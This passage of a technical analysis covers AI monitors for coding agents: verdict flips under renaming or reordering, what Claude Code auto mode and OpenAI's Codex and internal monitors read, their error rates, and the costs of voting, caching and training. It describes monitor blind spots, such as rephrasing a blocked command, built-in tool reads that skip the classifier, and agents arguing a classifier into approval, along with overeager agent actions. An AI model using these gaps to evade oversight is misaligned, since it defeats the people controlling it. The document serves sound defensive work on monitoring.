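| Treatment | Excess flips, renaming | Excess flips, reordering | Safe runs approved | Twins flagged | Pairs judged correctly in all four versions |
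|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 95 | 90 | 76 |
| Standard order, every path becomes PATH | 0 | 0 | 95 | 47 | 43 |
| Standard order, typed placeholders | 0 | 0 | 94 | 88 | 82 |

The last column counts a pair only if the monitor approves every version of the safe run and flags every version of its twin. Both treatments remove the excess flips, but the single label makes the payroll twins identical to the safe runs, so the monitor misses nearly all of those twins. In this example, typed placeholders lower detection by 2 points but raise the share of pairs that the monitor always gets right from 76 to 82 percent.

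## Deployed monitors and the cost of extra passes

Anthropic and OpenAI both run monitors on real agents and have published what those monitors read and how often they are wrong. Neither seems to have published a flip rate for renamed or reordered transcripts. But their reports show how often a monitor has to run, which can be combined with their price lists to estimate what each remedy would cost.

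### What Claude Code's classifier reads

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its auto mode, a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this model as a transcript classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time. The software removes the agent's comments and all tool results, so the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

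In Ana's case, the classifier would read her request, the calls in s1 to s4 and the proposed deletion. Those inputs would show that the agent had checked the archive, but not whether the check succeeded or what the retention rule was.

Anthropic's engineers removed the comments so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into an approval. They removed the tool results because an attacker can plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. They also tested other inputs:

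| Input to the classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| User messages, tool calls, comments and tool results | Worse performance on a test set of overeager actions |
| Tool calls only | Fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested |
| User messages and tool calls | The version Anthropic adopted |

With this fixed reduction, the classifier receives the same text for two runs that differ only in the wording of the agent's comments or the layout of the tool results. This is an improvement over canonicalization and permutation voting, which leave differences in wording untouched. But the classifier also receives the same text whether the archive check passed or failed, although the right verdicts differ. The reduction keeps user names, paths, tool names and the order of the calls, which may still affect the verdict.

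Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding transcripts to find out which ones the classifier missed. In response, Anthropic gave the classifier the repository's git status and whether a git push goes to a public, private or trusted destination. The same push command can be routine or can leak a company's code, depending on where it goes. These facts serve the same purpose as the descriptions in typed placeholders, and they come from the repository itself rather than its name.

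Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never received. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. Some of that 2 percent may be jitter, but Anthropic doesn't report how often an identical rerun changes the verdict. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

The way an action is written can also determine whether the classifier reads it at all. Anthropic says that file reads made with a built-in tool never reach the classifier, while shell commands do unless a user's rule allows them. If Ana's agent opened the retention rule with the built-in tool, the classifier wouldn't check that action, but it could check the equivalent `cat` command. A flip-rate test that ran only the classifier would miss this difference, so an engineer should test the whole system.

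In a published study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one approval request in each session with a dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. This suggests that the amount of earlier text has little effect on auto mode's classifier. The study didn't measure a flip rate, because it didn't run the same command with different histories.

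### The two stages of auto mode

The classifier works in two stages. Stage 1 answers only yes or no, without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, stage 2 reads the same text with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning. Anthropic gives these error rates in percent:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
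|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Both stages | 0.4 | 17 | 5.7 |

Stage 2 reduces wrongly blocked actions from 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it approves about one in nine of the overeager actions that stage 1 correctly flagged.

The figures for real overeager actions are imprecise because there are only 52 cases. A miss rate of 17 percent is about nine cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. The 6.6 percent figure corresponds to 3.4 cases, so it may be an average over several runs. If it is, the runs probably disagreed on at least one case.

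In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Rereading the transcript in another order would probably not correct this mistake, because the user's words stay the same.

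The consequences of an inconsistent verdict depend on what happens after a block. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason for the block and can try something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, a person takes over. If an agent proposed three equivalent versions of one dangerous command, each with an independent 17 percent chance of approval, there would be a 43 percent chance that at least one was approved. The true chance is probably lower, since the classifier may misread the user's permission in the same way each time. Measuring how often the verdict flips between equivalent commands would show how much lower.

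When Claude Code delegates part of a task to a second agent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does can look authorized. Anthropic therefore adds two classifier passes, one when the first agent delegates the task and one over the second agent's full history of actions before that agent returns its results.

### OpenAI's two monitors

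IT Brief Australia described a monitor that reads the transcripts of OpenAI's internal coding agents after they finish. OpenAI initially reported that the monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and read everything the agents saw and did, including their private reasoning. A researcher who works on the monitor says OpenAI reads each transcript several times with different monitors, some of which are older models.

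This is the closest thing to voting in either company's reports, but the votes come from different models rather than different orders. A second model may be a good use of extra passes. The judges that Weng and colleagues tested mostly flipped on different transcripts, so a second model may be right where the first is unstable. Nobody seems to have compared adding a second model with adding a second order on the same transcripts.

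OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a monitor that reviews actions before they run. Codex normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can use. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate reviewer can decide in the user's place whether to allow it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 internal actions, of which the reviewer had to read 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. In a test with synthetic overeager actions, it correctly denied 90.3 percent.

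The documentation page OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what the reviewer receives. The next table compares the three monitors.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | OpenAI's internal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it runs | Before riskier actions | Before actions outside the sandbox | After the run |
| User messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls | Yes | Relevant ones | Yes |
| Tool results | No | Relevant ones | Yes |
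| Agent's comments | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's private reasoning | No | No | Yes |

The reviewer in Codex can therefore find out whether Ana's archive passed its check, but it may also react to how the agent describes the result. An engineer adding canonicalization to auto mode would only have names and calls left to normalize, but for the other two monitors, the normalizer would also have to find every mention of a name in comments and results.

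Auto-review can also run read-only checks on the machine, though OpenAI says it rarely does. Such a check could show where a symbolic link points, which the transcript usually doesn't. But the verdict then depends on the machine's state at that moment, so an auditor who later runs the same model on the same transcript may get a different verdict. The operator should store the check results with the transcript.

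### The price of one pass and of five

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI's price list gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Sol. With either model, the input for one pass over a 50,000-token transcript costs $0.10. Reading the transcript in five different orders uses 250,000 input tokens and costs $0.50. A 500-token explanation would add half a cent per pass.

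Canonicalization needs only one pass. A program that applies fixed rules to 50,000 tokens of text uses almost no compute compared with a language model. But the rules change the length of the text. If a transcript has 400 mentions of files and users, and each description adds eight tokens, the input grows by 3,200 tokens and costs $0.0064 more. Replacing long paths with short labels offsets some of this increase.

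If a language model normalized the transcript by rewriting all of it, the model would have to read 50,000 tokens for $0.10 and write about 50,000 for $0.50. The total of $0.60, which excludes the monitor's own reading, is more than the cost of voting over five orders. If the model instead wrote only a table of names and descriptions, say 2,000 tokens, and a program made the replacements, the cost would fall to $0.12.

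The choice of monitor can matter more than the number of passes. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Running it on five orderings of the transcript would cost $0.025, a quarter of the price of a single pass with Sonnet 5.5. Whether five votes from the small model are better than one from the large model depends on how many of the small model's errors recur in every ordering.

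Haiku's price per token is five times as high when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and the higher price applies to the whole prompt. At 105,000 tokens, a pass costs $0.0525. If the normalizer shortened the same transcript to 95,000 tokens, a pass would cost $0.0095. Long descriptions beside each placeholder could push a transcript over the threshold.

Reviews that can wait are cheaper. Anthropic takes 50 percent off requests that it processes in batches. OpenAI takes 30 percent off eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window, and 40 percent off with an eight-hour window. A monitor can use these discounts if it reads finished runs, but not if it has to approve actions before the agent takes them. A two-hour window might be too slow even for OpenAI's internal monitor, since the company aims to have people review the monitor's more severe alerts within 30 minutes.

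### How reordering affects prompt caching

A language model's intermediate results for each token in a prompt depend on the tokens before it. Prompt caching saves these results so that a later request with the same beginning can reuse them. According to OpenAI's documentation, the whole reused part must match. If one token changes, the model must reprocess everything after it.

Saving text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reusing it costs 0.05 times that price on Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, and 0.1 times on many other models. On Sonnet 5.5, saving a million tokens costs $2.50 and reusing them costs $0.10.

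Different orders of a transcript share only the text before the first step that moves. Let *s* be the share of the transcript before that step and *k* the number of orders. If the operator caches the shared part, the input cost, measured in ordinary passes, is

*1.25s + 0.05(k − 1)s + k(1 − s)*.

For five passes over 50,000 tokens, this gives:

| Where the orders first differ | First pass | Each later pass | Total |
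|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (no caching) | $0.100 | $0.100 | $0.50 |
| After 10,000 tokens | $0.105 | $0.081 | $0.43 |
| After 25,000 tokens | $0.113 | $0.053 | $0.32 |
| After 40,000 tokens | $0.120 | $0.024 | $0.22 |
| Never (the same order five times) | $0.125 | $0.005 | $0.15 |

An operator could save money by reordering only steps near the end of a transcript, but then the vote wouldn't cover different orders of the earlier steps. In Ana's transcript, s1 can come before or after s2, so the orders differ almost from the beginning and caching saves very little.

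The costs in the table also change the comparison between new orders and reruns. For the $0.50 that five different orders cost, an operator could run one order 76 times, ignoring the cost of output. If *b* is again the variance of the score between orders and *w* the variance between reruns, the mean of the 76 reruns has variance *b + w/76*, while the mean of the five orders has variance *(b + w)/5*. The reruns give the lower variance when *b* is less than about 23 percent of *w*. So if a pilot shows that a monitor's scores vary mostly because of jitter between reruns, rerunning the canonical order is the cheaper way to steady them.

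To use the cache for parallel passes, the operator has to send one of the five orders first, wait for its response to begin, and then send the other four. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that saved text becomes available only after the first response starts, so sending all five at once means paying full price for each.

### Keeping the cache when a monitor runs before every action

Caching saves much more when a monitor repeatedly reads the same growing transcript. Suppose a run has 50 actions of 1,000 tokens each, and the monitor rereads the whole transcript each time an action is added. It reads 1,275,000 tokens in total, although the finished transcript has 50,000.

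| Treatment of earlier text | Input cost of the whole run |
|---|---|
| No caching | $2.55 |
| Caching, earlier text never changes | $0.25 |
| Caching, text near the start changes every time | $3.19 |

In the second row, the monitor pays once to save each new part and then reuses it. In the third, it pays the higher price to save text that it never reuses. A canonical form that changes as the run grows can therefore cost about 13 times as much as one that doesn't.

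Numbering placeholders by first appearance keeps the earlier text fixed, but re-sorting the whole transcript before each check can change it. A table of placeholders at the top of the prompt has the same problem, because every new file adds a row and shifts everything after it. Putting descriptions beside the placeholders where they appear in the transcript avoids this. Facts that change during the run, such as git status, should go after the cached text.

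Canonicalization can also improve caching. Anthropic notes that some programming languages, including Swift and Go, can write the fields of a tool call in a random order. Two copies of the same call may then differ, which breaks the cache. A normalizer that always writes the fields in the same order prevents this and also removes a source of inconsistent verdicts.

By default, the cache expires after five minutes without use. If actions are further apart, the operator can pay twice the normal input price to cache text for an hour. The example run would then cost about $0.32, still far below $2.55.

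Permutation voting can also use the cache if the operator shuffles only the steps added since the last check. Suppose the monitor runs only before riskier actions, so that ten checks cover the 50 steps. The operator keeps five versions of the transcript, and before each check the software appends the new steps to each version in a different admissible order. Earlier text never changes, so each version can reuse its own cache. The five versions cost about $0.74 over the run, compared with $2.75 without caching. But because steps never move past an earlier check, the scheme can't remove the effect of a step's position if it could have come on either side of that check.

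### Voting only on flagged transcripts

Most transcripts are harmless, so an operator may want to spend extra passes only on doubtful ones. Auto mode does this with reasoning, and the same design would work with orders. Suppose the first pass flags 8.5 percent of transcripts, as auto mode's stage 1 did with harmless tool calls, and each of these gets four more passes in new orders. The average is

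*1 + 0.085 × 4 = 1.34 passes*.

For 50,000-token transcripts, that costs about $0.13 each instead of $0.50. Violations would raise the average a little, but they are rare.

The drawback is that the monitor never rereads a transcript that the first pass wrongly marks "safe". In the next table, each order has the same independent chance of flagging a transcript. Selective voting takes a majority over five orders, but only if the first one flags the transcript.

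| Chance of a flag in each order | Flagged by one pass | Flagged by selective voting | Flagged by five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 70% | 64% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 99% |

If the transcripts in the third row are unsafe, selective voting catches fewer of them than a single pass does, while full voting catches more. Selective voting can only remove flags, so it never improves detection at a fixed threshold. The two stages of auto mode likewise reduced false alarms and increased misses.

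Selective voting also loses its invariance if the first pass reads the steps in the order received, because the swapped version of a transcript might then get a vote when the original doesn't. Using the canonical order for the first pass solves this, but the choice of canonical order still determines which violations get a second reading.

A cautious first stage, as in Anthropic's approach, sends more violations to the second stage. The operator can make the first pass cautious by giving it a lower threshold than the final verdict. The operator can also vote on a random 1 percent of the transcripts marked safe in the first pass, which raises the average only from 1.34 to 1.38 passes. Over a million transcripts, these checks would cover about 9,150 "safe" verdicts and show how often other orders would have overturned them.

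Caching the first pass for the second doesn't always save money. If stage 2 reads exactly the same text as stage 1, caching makes the second reading almost free but adds 25 percent to the cost of every first reading. With 8.5 percent of transcripts flagged, the average input cost is 1.25 ordinary passes with caching and 1.09 without. Caching saves money only if stage 1 flags more than about 26 percent. This limit applies to a monitor that reads each finished transcript once, but not to auto mode, where the next check reuses most of the same text anyway.

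### Voting near the threshold and stopping early

If the first pass returns a score, the operator can apply voting to transcripts near the threshold instead of those above it. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and 6 percent of transcripts score between 0.50 and 0.90. Running four extra passes on these brings the average to 1.24 passes per transcript. This method rechecks "safe" verdicts that were nearly "unsafe" and skips extra passes for transcripts that scored 0.98.

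It still depends on the first score being roughly right. If a transcript scores 0.20 in the first order but would score above 0.70 in each of four others, the operator would never see the four higher scores, because the first is far outside the range. To choose the range, the operator can score a few hundred transcripts in several orders and measure how much each transcript's score usually varies.

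Early stopping gives every transcript more than one reading, but it saves fewer passes than selective voting, because even an obviously harmless transcript takes three of the five. Combining the two methods helps only slightly. A flagged transcript already has one vote for "unsafe". If each of the other four orders has a 10 percent chance of agreeing, the vote takes 3.2 more passes on average instead of four, which lowers the overall average from 1.34 passes per transcript to about 1.27.

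The costs in the next table are for a million transcripts of 50,000 tokens, with Sonnet 5.5 and no caching or batch discount.

| Method | Average passes | Input cost | "Safe" verdicts that get another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass on the canonical form | 1 | $100,000 | None |
| Vote near the threshold | 1.24 | $124,000 | Those just below the threshold |
| Vote on flagged transcripts | 1.34 | $134,000 | None |
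| Five votes with early stopping | At least 3 | At least $300,000 | All |
| Five votes | 5 | $500,000 | All |

For a monitor that already canonicalizes its input, the best starting point seems to be voting only on transcripts that score near the threshold, with random checks on the rest. Voting on every transcript is easier to justify where a missed violation would be very harmful, such as before a deletion on a production database.

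### How long extra passes take

Delay matters most when an agent has to wait for the verdict. Suppose five passes take 4, 5, 5, 6 and 12 seconds.

| Way of running them | Delay |
|---|---|
| One after another | 32 seconds |
| In parallel, waiting for all five | 12 seconds |
| In parallel, stopping once three verdicts match | 5 seconds if the three fastest agree |

The more passes a monitor runs, the more likely it is to be delayed by a slow one. If each pass has a 5 percent chance of being unusually slow, the chance that at least one of five will be is 23 percent. A majority vote can ignore a slow pass once three others agree, but the mean and the maximum require every score. Stopping a parallel vote early reduces the delay but saves little money, because the monitor has already read most of the input by then.

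A pass can also time out before returning a verdict. OpenAI reports timeouts to Codex separately from denials, and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe. An operator who combines verdicts from five orders also needs a rule for timeouts, for instance that three returned verdicts are enough.

The total delay depends on how many actions need a check. Trębacz and colleagues say they track added latency but don't give a figure. If each of the 720 reviews in their example took five seconds, agents would wait a total of one hour per 10,000 actions. Running five orders one after another would raise this to five hours, while running them in parallel would keep it closer to one. If the monitor had to check all 10,000 actions, even a single pass would take almost 14 hours. A good list of actions that need no review therefore saves more time than a faster method of voting.

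Caching can also reduce the time before the first output token, by up to 80 percent according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*. This time is nearly the whole wait for a monitor that answers with a single token, as auto mode's stage 1 does. A monitor that reasons before its verdict also needs time to generate the reasoning, which caching doesn't shorten.

### Paying for training once

Training a monitor on renamed and reordered transcripts costs money up front but adds no passes once the monitor is deployed. As a rough guide, OpenAI still lists GPT-4.1 training at $25 per million tokens and input to the trained model at $3 per million. At those prices, one training pass over 1,000 transcripts of 50,000 tokens, each in four versions, would cost $5,000.

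Each reading by the trained model would then cost $0.15. If training replaced four extra votes per transcript, it would save $0.60 per transcript and pay for itself after about 8,300 transcripts. If it replaced selective voting, which adds only 0.34 passes per transcript, it would pay for itself after about 98,000. Training on the data three times would triple both numbers. A company that monitors millions of transcripts would recover the cost quickly, but a small team might never recover it.

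The calculation leaves out several expenses. Someone has to label the original transcripts, unless the monitor is trained on its own average output over several orders. Engineers also have to test whether training reduced the flip rate on new kinds of transcript.

The trained model may also not last long. OpenAI has closed this service to new users and keeps existing trained models available only until it retires the models they are based on. Most operators would therefore have to train a model with downloadable weights themselves, and repeat the training whenever they moved to a better model. A rule-based normalizer can stay in place when the monitor changes, but the operator still has to choose a new threshold and remeasure the flip rate.
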